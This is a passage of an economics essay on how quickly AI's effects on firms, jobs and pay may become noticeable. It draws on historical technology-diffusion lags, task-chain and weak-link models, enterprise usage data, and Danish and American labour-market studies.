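Productivity growth did pick up. In January 2000, David saw it returning to about 2% a year but thought it was too early to say whether that would last. Later official figures put growth in output per hour close to 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly double the rate of the previous two decades. Most economists who have broken down the rise give much of the credit to making and using computers. Growth slowed again just before smartphones arrived, and they did not revive it.

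Ordinary workers noticed computers years before the effect showed up in national productivity. Census surveys collected by Esposito and Zhang show that 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. A secretary whose typewriter was replaced by a computer in 1988 saw the change at least seven years before it appeared in the productivity figures. About four in ten households had a computer in 1999, 22 years after the first mass-market models.

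Electric motors and computers both took a long time to deliver the productivity gains economists expected. Motors changed what factories could do, and most families saw only the results, whereas computers reached workers' desks before they did much for firms. AI looks more like the computer in this respect, which is a reason not to rely on productivity figures to show its effects before people notice them.

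### Why the internet and the smartphone were faster

The internet reached about four in ten American homes in 2000, five years after it opened fully to commercial traffic. It could spread that fast because most of the expensive parts were already in place. A family with a computer and a telephone line needed only a modem and a subscription, and by 2000 about half of households had a computer. Unlike a refrigerator, the internet also became more useful with each person who joined.

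Smartphones had similar advantages. When Apple released the iPhone in 2007, most American adults already had a mobile phone and replaced it every couple of years. The networks already existed, and phone companies spread the price of a new handset over a monthly contract. In Pew's surveys, 35% of adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 56% did in 2013. People soon noticed changes in how they navigated, took photographs and filled spare time.

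The internet and the smartphone are the most encouraging precedents for a fast AI timeline, but their waits look short largely because the count starts late. Engineers connected the first computers to ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969, and IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994. The count also leaves out the years it took to build cheap computers and mobile networks and for people to get used to them, because those years are counted toward the adoption of other technologies.

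Internet access also spread much faster than heavy use of it. About half of American homes were online in 2001, but online shopping made up only about 1% of retail sales in 2000 and about 11% in 2019, according to the Census Bureau. To sell online, shops needed warehouses, delivery networks, ways to handle returns and customers who trusted them. A household in 2001 could reasonably have said that the internet had changed how it sent messages and read the news but had barely changed how it shopped.

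### Lags across countries

A handful of famous technologies in one rich country is a small and biased sample, since few people write histories of technologies that failed to spread. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tried to improve on this with data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. The published version, which appeared under the same title in 2010, lowers the average to 45 years.

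For most countries nobody recorded when the first steamship or telephone arrived, so the economists inferred the date from later figures, such as the tonnage of the merchant fleet. Their equation relates the logarithm of that figure to the size and income of the economy, a steady trend, and a multiple of ln(*t* − *T*), where *T* is the year of adoption. The slope of ln(*t* − *T*) is 1/(*t* − *T*), so this term adds ten times as much to growth five years after adoption as it does after fifty. If two countries' fleets are growing in the same year and one's growth is slowing more sharply, the equation gives that country a later adoption date. The estimated dates for steam and motor ships are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

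This method is ingenious, but its estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn estimate the trend and the multiplier from American figures and assume they hold everywhere. They had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology and kept 836. They dropped nearly a third because the equation implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. The average of 47 years is best read as "several decades".

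The trend over time is more informative. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster, and this acceleration began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the work to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Newer technologies don't always spread faster, though. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37. The figure for electric cars depends on treating a 1973 General Motors prototype as the invention, although Americans were buying electric cars around 1900.

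The trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted evidently don't extend as far as AI. For something invented in 2022, their equations give a lag of about ten years in rich countries and about eight in developing ones, which would mean that developing countries get new technology first. Nothing in the history of computers or the internet supports that as a general rule.

A more basic reason these averages can't date a visible change is that the lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, while the three tests depend on when half of households or a tenth of workers feel an effect. The lag for AI in the United States is already over. The estimates are more useful for the years after a country starts using a technology. Developing economies that have adopted a technology still use it, on average, about half as intensively as rich ones, and this gap had not closed for most of the older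 technologies.

### Moving the starting date

In November 2026 Esposito and Zhang compared how quickly electricity, the personal computer, the internet and generative AI spread, counting years from each technology's "first usable product". In years five and six, 39 to 45% of American adults were using generative AI. Home internet access reached that range in year five, personal computer ownership in year 22 and electric service in year 26. By this measure, generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet and roughly four times as fast as the personal computer.

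The count for AI starts in February 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continued text that a person typed in. Researchers played with it, but hardly anyone else could have found a use for it. Most people would start the count from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 3.7 years later, in November 2022. The table shows how long each technology took to reach roughly four in ten homes or adults from different starting points. It adds ARPANET to the dates that Esposito and Zhang use. AlexNet is the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI research.

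| | From an early breakthrough | From the first usable product | From the mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric service | 40 years (Edison's station, 1882) | 26 years (power line from Niagara, 1896) | no agreed date |
| Personal computer | 28 years (microprocessor, 1971) | 22 years (first mass-market models, 1977) | 18 years (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Home internet | 31 years (ARPANET, 1969) | 5 years (commercial opening, 1995) | no agreed date |
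| Generative AI | 11 to 12 years (AlexNet, 2012) | 5 to 6 years (GPT-2, 2019) | 1.3 to 2.3 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AI spread about ten times as fast as the personal computer if we count from the releases of ChatGPT and the IBM PC, and a little over twice as fast if we count from the breakthroughs. Seven years after GPT-2, or three and a half years after ChatGPT, 45% of employed adults were using generative AI at work. Computers took sixteen years from 1977 to reach that level at work, or twelve years from the IBM PC.

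The rows also count different things, as Esposito and Zhang note. A home with electric service had wiring and a monthly bill, and a computer in 1999 often cost more than a thousand dollars. AI adoption looks faster partly because the count includes anyone who has opened a free website.

Using the same kind of starting date for AI and the computer matters most in forecasting. If the computer's economic benefits date from the American productivity rise of 1995, they arrived 24 years after the microprocessor, 18 after the first mass-market computers and 14 after the IBM PC. Adding 24 years to AlexNet, 18 to GPT-2 or 14 to ChatGPT gives 2036 or 2037 each time. Mismatched starting dates can give almost any answer. For example, adding 24 years to ChatGPT's launch gives 2046, while adding 14 to AlexNet gives 2026. The matched dates agree because AI and the computer happened to take about the same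 time to get from one stage to the next, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm anything. It only shows that much of the disagreement over starting dates disappears when people apply one rule consistently.

Measured by depth of use, AI matches an earlier point in history. It is used in 6.3% of working hours, which is close to the 5% of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899. Motors took about twenty more years to supply half. But David, who helped popularise the comparison between motors and computers, warns against drawing this kind of parallel. Matching numbers can be a coincidence, and the later spread of motors depended on decisions that people had not yet made.

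### Engels' pause

In the histories so far, most people did benefit, but late. In Engels' pause, which Lambert fears AI could repeat, most workers waited about two generations. The economic historian Robert Allen (not the Allen who wrote the Federal Reserve note on AI adoption) named the pause in a 2009 article after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. On the figures Allen used, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages after inflation rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output from 1840 to 1900, rising by 123% after inflation while output per worker rose by 90%.

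In Allen's explanation, the new machinery made capital more valuable while it was still scarce. Profits took a growing share of income, and owners reinvested much of them. Wages caught up once the country had built enough factories, railways and houses.

Other historians doubt that there was much of a pause. The answer depends heavily on the price index, because nobody kept a consistent record of what working families bought. Charles Feinstein's index, which Allen used, shows wages barely growing. Gregory Clark calculated prices differently and found a larger rise, and Allen then defended a version close to Feinstein's. Nicholas Crafts accepted that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but argued that labour's share of national income hardly changed. On his account, pay kept up with the value of what workers made, but the things they bought, such as food and housing, rose in price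 relative to the things they made. If Crafts is right, the episode is weaker evidence that machines take workers' income than people who cite it about AI tend to assume.

Neither side claims that most British workers prospered quickly, which matters for a forecast of pay. Averages also hide some very visible changes. Britain had something like 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and perhaps 40,000 by 1850, and their pay collapsed well before most of them left the trade. A weaver's family could not have missed the industrial revolution in 1830, even if the average wage had hardly moved. AI could likewise meet the test for jobs and pay by reducing them, long before it raises living standards.

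Britain in 1800 is otherwise a bad model for a rich country now. It was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, its population doubled between 1800 and 1850, and tariffs kept grain expensive. Most workers couldn't vote, and there was no unemployment insurance.

### Matching the comparison to the test

In all these cases, people could get the technology well before it changed much. They then had to wait for something else, such as seed that suited the soil, a new factory or a delivery network. The wait was short when what they needed already existed. Checking whether it exists for each use of AI is a better guide than any average lag.

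Hybrid corn is a good comparison for work whose results anyone can check. An Iowa farmer could plant a few rows of the new seed next to the old, compare them at harvest, and plant more the next year without anyone's permission. A programmer who runs an AI's code against a set of tests is in much the same position. A patient who gets a diagnosis from a chatbot can't test it this way, and neither can a parent choosing between two ways of teaching a child to read.

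The comparison with electricity is weakest on price. In the late 1990s the economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison because computers were getting cheaper far faster than electricity ever had. David replied that, on one estimate, the price of computing services had fallen by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, not far from electricity's 7.0% a year over the first half of the century. AI's price has fallen much faster than either, since a 13-fold fall is a drop of 92% in a year. David's other reply still has force. He argued that cheap power didn't rearrange the machines on a factory floor, and that the pace of change depended on how hard it was to change everything around the motor. Unlike a motor, though, AI might be able to do some of that rearranging itself.

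The personal computer seems the closest precedent for AI in office work. Firms in 1985 had to buy computers and teach people to use them, but firms in 2026 already have computers, and their staff can type requests to an AI in ordinary English. This should make the early stage of adoption several years shorter than it was for the computer. It does much less to shorten the later stage, in which firms work out which jobs, forms and departments they no longer need.

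The internet and the smartphone are suitable comparisons for anything AI can deliver through a screen people already own, without anyone else having to act, such as answers to questions, tutoring and help with a letter. For these uses, a large change within five or six years of a good product would be normal. The comparison no longer fits once a service needs a licensed person to take responsibility for it, or somebody to come to the house. For a new kind of household machine, the refrigerator is a more cautious comparison. Refrigerators took about twenty years to spread from fewer than one in ten American homes to four in five, even though most of those homes already had somewhere to plug one in.

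## Estimating the delay inside firms

A family can use a refrigerator on the day it arrives, but most of the changes AI might make to jobs and services have to go through firms first. A firm can give every employee an expert-level model without its customers noticing anything for years.

An imaginary insurer that handles storm-damage claims first has to find a use for the model, such as reading claim letters and working out what each policy covers. It then has to give the model access to its policy records, which may be in a 1990s database that only two employees understand. It also has to check the output, because wrongly paying a claim costs money and wrongly refusing one can lead to a lawsuit. If the checks go well, the insurer can reorganize jobs so that fewer people process claims and more handle disputes. After that, it can change what it sells, perhaps by promising to pay small claims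 within an hour. Employees notice when their jobs change, but policyholders notice only when the insurer pays faster or charges less.

Redesigning jobs takes time partly because there is rarely one obvious way to do it. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Gans, gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could have one person both advise doctors and oversee the AI, or it could hire a specialist to oversee the AI. The two designs need different training and recruitment, and the hospital may have to try one before it learns that the other would have worked better.

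### One slow step

Suppose the insurer handles a claim in ten steps of an hour each, and AI cuts nine of them to a minute each. The work falls from 10 hours to 1 hour 9 minutes. Even an AI that did those nine steps instantly would save only another nine minutes. Now suppose each claim also waits two weeks for a manager to approve it. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the customer's total wait drops from 346 hours to about 337, or by less than 3%. The insurer needs almost 90% less labour per claim, so AI could change jobs there long before customers notice faster service.

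Economists call steps like the approval weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general rule, which in its simplest form is:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the amount done of task *i*, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If a firm could do unlimited amounts of every task but one, its output would equal the amount it could do of that task. With σ = ½ the formula becomes 1/*Y* = Σ 1/*Y*ᵢ, which has the same form as the claims arithmetic. If *Y*ᵢ is the number of times an hour somebody can do step *i*, then 1/*Y*ᵢ is the hours that step takes, and 1/*Y* is the total for all the steps.

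Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of the growth in American productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had never automated any task beyond those machines already did in 1950, even with the machines improving at their actual pace. The exact figure is unreliable because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". But if the estimate is even roughly right, a model that gets better at steps it already does will add little, and most of the gain will come when it takes over the next step. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

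The arithmetic leaves out Gans's point that workers can spend the time they save on the remaining step. A claims handler who spends three hours instead of one on the difficult judgement saves less time but may reach a fairer decision. Customers would then get some of the benefit as better quality, which is harder to notice than a shorter wait.

### Why gains can stay small and then jump

If an employee has to check the AI's work after every step, the checking uses up much of the time saved. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies "AI chains", in which AI does several adjoining steps, passing its results from one to the next, and the employee checks only the last.

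A longer chain of steps takes no extra checking, but it is more likely to fail. Suppose each attempt takes *t* minutes of an employee's time, and the AI's chances of getting the steps right are *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ. If the employee retries until an attempt succeeds, the expected time is *t*/(*q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ). With ten steps, the employee would need about 35 attempts on average if the AI has a 70% chance on each step, while one attempt is usually enough if the chance is 99%.

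The order of the work also affects how much time AI saves. A lecturer's background research, slides and examples come one after another, so AI can do them in a single chain. A tutor does similar tasks between exchanges with a student, so AI saves much less time there, even if it is just as good at each task.

Demirer and colleagues show how a jump can arise with a product that takes two steps to make. One step is short but needs a skilled worker and is hard for AI. The other is long, routine and easy for AI. In the table, quality is the AI's chance of completing the routine step. Its chance of completing the skilled step is quality raised to the sixth power. Cost combines the workers' time with their level of skill.

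| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Two workers, no AI | 18 |
| 0.5 | AI helps with the routine step | 14 |
| 0.75 | AI helps with the routine step | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | AI does both steps, and one less skilled worker checks | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | AI does both steps, and one less skilled worker checks | 4.2 |
| 1 | AI does both steps, and one less skilled worker checks | 2 |

As quality rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cost falls by about a tenth. From 0.75 to 0.9, the cost falls by two thirds, because doing without the skilled worker becomes cheaper at about 0.77.

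This depends on the generous assumption that a less skilled worker who sees only the final result can tell whether the skilled step went right. A well-written letter refusing a claim may not reveal that the AI misread the policy. When a firm discovers mistakes only months later, it has good reason to keep a skilled person in the middle of the chain, and the jump comes later or not at all.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues compared lists of the tasks in American occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The tasks people give to AI tend to sit next to each other in the workflow. In occupations where the AI-suitable tasks are scattered, people give fewer of them to AI, and a given kind of task is more likely to go to AI if the tasks next to it do too. These patterns fit the theory, though an AI model supplied the order of the tasks, and the researchers don't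 claim to have shown cause and effect. The data don't show a jump in anyone's costs.

If the theory is right, small gains in 2026 are weak evidence about gains in 2029. Different jobs have their difficult steps in different places, so people would be more likely to see one service change abruptly while others stayed the same than to see everything change at once.

### When tailoring AI doesn't pay

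Some firms won't automate a task even if AI can do it perfectly, because the system would cost more than it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A camera system that took over the checking would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than it would cost to build. An industrial bakery with hundreds of workers could save much more for the same cost. The "minimum viable scale" is the size at which the system costs the same as the labor it replaces.

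The Brookings article applies this test to 414 tasks that AI could do by analysing images, using American wages from 2022. Automation would be profitable for only 23% of the work, measured by what employers spent on that work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at a competitive price, the profitable share would rise to as much as 88%.

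Falling costs have probably made the 23% figure much too low. General-purpose models can now assess a photograph without special training, so the bakery could try the idea with a phone and a subscription. Custom software is also cheaper, now that engineers with AI agents can rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines in weeks or months. Chatbots are already the kind of shared product behind the 88% figure, since millions of customers split the development cost.

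But the price of running a model was only part of the bakery's problem. Someone still has to photograph the flour, which may take as long as looking at it. The five bakers would also save only about half an hour each per day, or about three tenths of one baker's working time in total, which isn't enough for the owner to cut a job. The bakery gains only if the bakers use that time to make something customers will buy. Small firms will probably get most of their AI through products they already pay for, such as booking and accounting software, and have to wait for the makers of those products to add it.

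### Spending that hides the gains

Firms that do go ahead can look less productive at first, which is the dip in the productivity J-curve. Suppose the insurer has 100 employees handling claims and moves ten of them to cleaning up records, building the new system and training colleagues. It now settles 10% fewer claims with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten employees are producing something valuable, but official statistics count little of it as output. Once the system works, the insurer settles more claims than before with the same 100 people. The statistics then overstate its productivity growth because they left out most of the earlier investment.

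*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computers and software were counted. An earlier draft (2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. These figures imply that the official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates, which is much too small to hide a transformation that most people would otherwise have noticed.

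The J-curve is also easy to use as an excuse for failed projects. An insurer that spends two years on a system that never works shows the same early dip in productivity as one whose system later succeeds. Demirer and colleagues cite an analysis of American census data in which AI adoption lowered firms' productivity at first. Either a J-curve or wasted spending could explain that drop, and an investor or forecaster couldn't tell which without seeing whether productivity later rose.

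### What organisations do with ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how deeply firms use AI. It covers customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold. Among organisations that had already joined by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so roughly half of the total growth came from existing customers. Growth sped up in early 2026 for old and new customers at the same time. If this acceleration had depended mainly on experience, it should have come sooner for organisations that joined earlier. An improvement in the product seems a better explanation, which suggests that depth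 of use can rise within months, before a firm has reorganised.

However, the amount of text is a poor measure of the work done. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the time AI saved the average American worker rose by only about half between late 2024 and early 2026. The comparison is rough because their survey covers all workers and a slightly longer period, but the benefit needn't grow fourfold when the amount of text does.

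Employees' requests also suggest that most firms were still near the start of the process. In a typical week, more than half of active users got help with documents or technical writing, and nearly half with technical computer work. Drafting messages was also common. These tasks are mostly single steps within existing jobs. Trainees and other early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation, while executives sent fewer. However, message records can't show whether a firm has redesigned its jobs, and almost all the text in the study came from chat rather than from agents.

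The customers were also unusual firms. Among publicly traded American companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, against 424 for companies without an account. Customers had also tended to invest more in research and in running their organisations before they signed up. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that such firms are better placed to find uses for AI and fit it into their work. But larger customers used it less per employee, so a big firm may buy AI early and still take a long time to spread it through its offices.

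### Putting years on the steps

These durations are rough guesses. A large insurer sets its budget once a year, so finding a use and getting the money for it could take six months to a year. Connecting the old records might take another one to two years. Checking could take a year, since the insurer will want to see how well the system works during winter storms as well as summer ones. Redrawing jobs might take one to two years, and designing and launching a new kind of policy about another year. In sequence, these steps would take four and a half to seven years, or perhaps three to five if some overlap.

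A ten-person software company could go through the same steps in a few months. It has little old data to connect, automatic tests check much of the AI's code, and the few people affected can discuss the change together. Both delays are measured from when a suitable product goes on sale.

### Two thresholds: competence and coordination

These guesses assume that AI joins a firm made up mostly of people. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, ask in *Organizing Intelligence* what it would take for firms made up mostly of AI to beat mostly human ones. They stress that their model describes possible scenarios and isn't a forecast. The model separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, or the ability to work well with others.

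An AI can be more competent than every individual in a firm but less competent than the firm as a whole. In one example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The product needs both skills, so Imas and colleagues measure competence by the harmonic mean, which is low if either skill is low. Alone, each person scores 1.8. Together they average 5 at each task, so the pair scores 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at each task would score 3, which is well above either person but well below the pair.

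Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example, output per worker is

*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *L* is competence, *m* is the number of workers, human or AI, and *c* is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone informed and working towards the same goal. Output per worker peaks when *m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. With *c* at 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once *c* passes 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

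The competence threshold is the point at which AI beats every human at every task. Crossing it makes AI firms cheaper but not larger. If AI crosses the coordination threshold, where *c* equals 1, a single giant AI firm can take over a large market.

People can lose their jobs before AI reaches either threshold, and how quickly depends on which of AI's abilities is improving. In one simulation, AI gets steadily more competent, and a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its human specialists. In another, AI gets better at coordination, and all twelve human specialists keep their jobs until *c* reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones and all twelve jobs disappear at once, so a forecaster who watched only employment would see no warning.

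Imas and colleagues think current AI is poor at coordination. They cite 2026 work by Ord implying that doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by only about 40 to 60%. They also cite 2025 tests in which teams of agents failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so those failure rates are probably out of date. Ord's estimate also doesn't count the time agents save by working in parallel. There is no standard measure of coordination yet, and Imas and colleagues want researchers to build one by testing how output grows with the number of copies of a model.

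### New firms built around AI

People who expect fast change can reply that customers don't have to wait for the old insurer to adapt. A new company has no 1990s database to connect and no existing jobs to redesign. It can plan its work around AI from the start, much as the builders of new factories could plan for electric motors. According to research that Imas and colleagues cite, startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable startups of the same age and have fewer layers of management.

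This argument works well for anything a customer can buy and use entirely on a screen. Disruption so far has been greatest on online freelance platforms, where a client can replace one person with an AI without reorganising anything. The argument is weaker for the insurer's rival, which would still need a licence, money in reserve and customers who trusted it to pay claims. Customers of either company would also still have to wait for a roofer after a storm took off their roof.

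New firms also need time to grow. If companies built around AI have 1% of a market today and their share doubles every year, they will pass half in a little under six years. If their share grows by 30% a year, they will need about fifteen. Online shops had no old stores to protect either, but they took decades to win much of the retail market.

Established firms may respond well before that, because losing even a few per cent of their customers gives managers a reason to hurry. An insurer that would otherwise have spent two years working on its old database might buy the rival or pay a supplier to copy it. New firms could shorten the delay at established firms by a year or two while their own market share is still small.

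## Estimating when people would notice it in their jobs and pay

However a firm reorganises, its employees have to learn to use AI and sometimes have to move to another occupation, which can slow adoption. They may also notice AI's effects before anyone else. A claims handler will know that her employer has stopped hiring claims handlers long before a policyholder gets a faster payment.

### What workers use AI for

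The quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming began asking people in August 2025 which parts of their jobs they use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of nearly 14,000 workers up to May 2026. Workers type in their job title and see the ten tasks rated most important for that occupation in a US government database. They tick the tasks that are part of their job, then the ones they regularly use AI to help with.

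Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% do in only about one in six. Among tasks, AI use is highest for reading documents for technical information, at 61%. About 79% of software developers use AI at work, compared with 10% of licensed practical nurses and 5% of animal caretakers. The figures for single occupations can be based on as few as 20 people, which may be why 61% of construction equipment operators appear to use AI.

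In some jobs that look ideal for AI, far fewer workers use it than expected. Based on what language models can do, the researchers would expect 54% of receptionists to use AI, but 8% do. They would expect 61% of customer service representatives to use it, and 30% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that many of these workers handle confidential data, or lack technical skills or a reason to experiment. The survey can also miss AI's effect on these jobs, because if a company gives half its calls to an AI system, the staff who answer the other half can truthfully say that they don't use AI.

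Whether workers use AI for a task depends more on their habits than on the task. The task alone explains only 11% of the variation in who uses AI for it, while the task and the worker together explain 44%. People also seem to carry the habit from one task to another, as they are more likely to use AI for a given task when their other tasks are ones for which AI is popular. If this reflects learning, use will deepen even without better models, but probably slowly. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for only 0.4 more tasks than newer users, and the average user's hours with it at work have been flat since late 2024.

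Employers can speed up workers' use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, covering 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% used one daily, compared with 41% and 7% where employers had done none of these. Some of that difference may come from whom those employers hire, and even with their support most workers didn't use AI every day.

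### Where the saved time goes

Most of the saved time goes back into work. Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The extra work can be useful without raising any output figure, as when a teacher plans a lesson faster and then talks to a struggling pupil.

AI also creates work. In workplaces with some chatbot policy, tool or training, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and another quarter were fitting AI into the workplace. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten still had extra work because of chatbots, largely from monitoring and responding to pupils' use.

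In experiments that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, people overestimated the time they saved. Danish users who report the largest savings are more likely to report new tasks. Workers have little reason to tell the boss about saved time if it brings neither a pay rise nor an earlier finish, and this also slows the reorganisation of their jobs.

### Pay in the Danish records

Denmark's statistics office let Humlum and Vestergaard link the survey answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9% more than similar non-users, but they also earned more before ChatGPT existed. To account for that earlier gap, the study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed. If both groups' pay rose by 6% after November 2022, the estimated effect would be zero, even if users earned more to begin with.

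The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same held for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

An average effect below 2% doesn't by itself show that few people were affected. If AI had raised pay by 10% for one user in ten and done nothing for the rest, the average effect would be 1%, too small for this study to detect. But 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. At the end of 2024, Denmark was far below the threshold for jobs and pay.

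Chatbot users did change occupation more often. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had grown by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, though people often switch because the new job pays better. Chatbots may help people enter a new line of work, or newcomers may use them more because they need more help. The link between chatbot use and switching was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of education that a chatbot doesn't shorten.

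These records stop before AI agents came into wide use. The method also misses anything that affects users and non-users alike, such as an employer hiring fewer of both.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The evidence that people have already lost jobs to AI comes mainly from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much language models could help with their tasks and divides them into fifths.

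Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three-fifths rose by 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

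This gap has opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Base pay has barely diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper.

Critics have proposed several other causes for the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but these occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates, and adjusting for this barely changes the estimate. The pandemic explains more of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but a return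 to the pre-pandemic level can't explain the other 17.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The most exposed jobs go largely to graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's share of graduates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths drops from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it drops from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. They argue that AI is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. They also find a gap in occupations that employ few graduates.

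The ADP firms aren't typical either. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, so the finding is most convincing for office jobs in those industries.

The Danish study found that young people's share of employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. On the least favourable reading of the estimates, those workplaces could account for less than a quarter of the fall. Firms might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which this comparison wouldn't detect. In that case, the early losses would result from managers' forecasts, which could change.

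AI probably explains part of the gap in the United States, though nobody has shown how much, because the gap has kept widening for more than three years after the pandemic boom reversed.

More recent figures suggest that the effect may be spreading to older workers. Esposito and Zhang cite a tracker by the data company Revelio Labs, which applies a similar method to workers' profiles. In August 2026 it showed a gap of 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations. The ADP data show a much smaller gap among older workers, so the 7% figure needs confirmation from another source.

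### How a calm average can hide this

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. Young workers in those occupations were therefore less than 6% of the sample. An 11% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about 0.6%, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. A graduate looking for a first job in customer support faced a bad market while total employment was growing.

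People who never get hired haven't lost a job, but it seems fair for the jobs test to count them as having changed occupation. A shortfall of 19% in a group that size is about 1% of all workers. If AI caused the whole shortfall and the sample represented the country, the looser version of the test, one worker in a hundred, would be met about now. With the estimates adjusted for education, the shortfall would be about 0.5% of all workers or less.

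The main threshold is ten times higher, and a fall in junior hiring alone is unlikely to reach it. Over five years, roughly twice as many people pass through those ages as are in them at any one time, so most junior hiring in exposed occupations would have to disappear to reach it. The threshold will probably be reached only if AI starts to affect experienced workers or pay.

How employers cut jobs also affects when people would notice. If 4% of an occupation's workers leave it for good each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation takes 17 years to halve. Layoffs could halve it in a few months, so a switch from slower hiring to dismissals would affect the date more than a few extra points on the young workers' gap. In the ADP data, dismissals and resignations combined have become rarer since 2022, in both exposed and unexposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California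 unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

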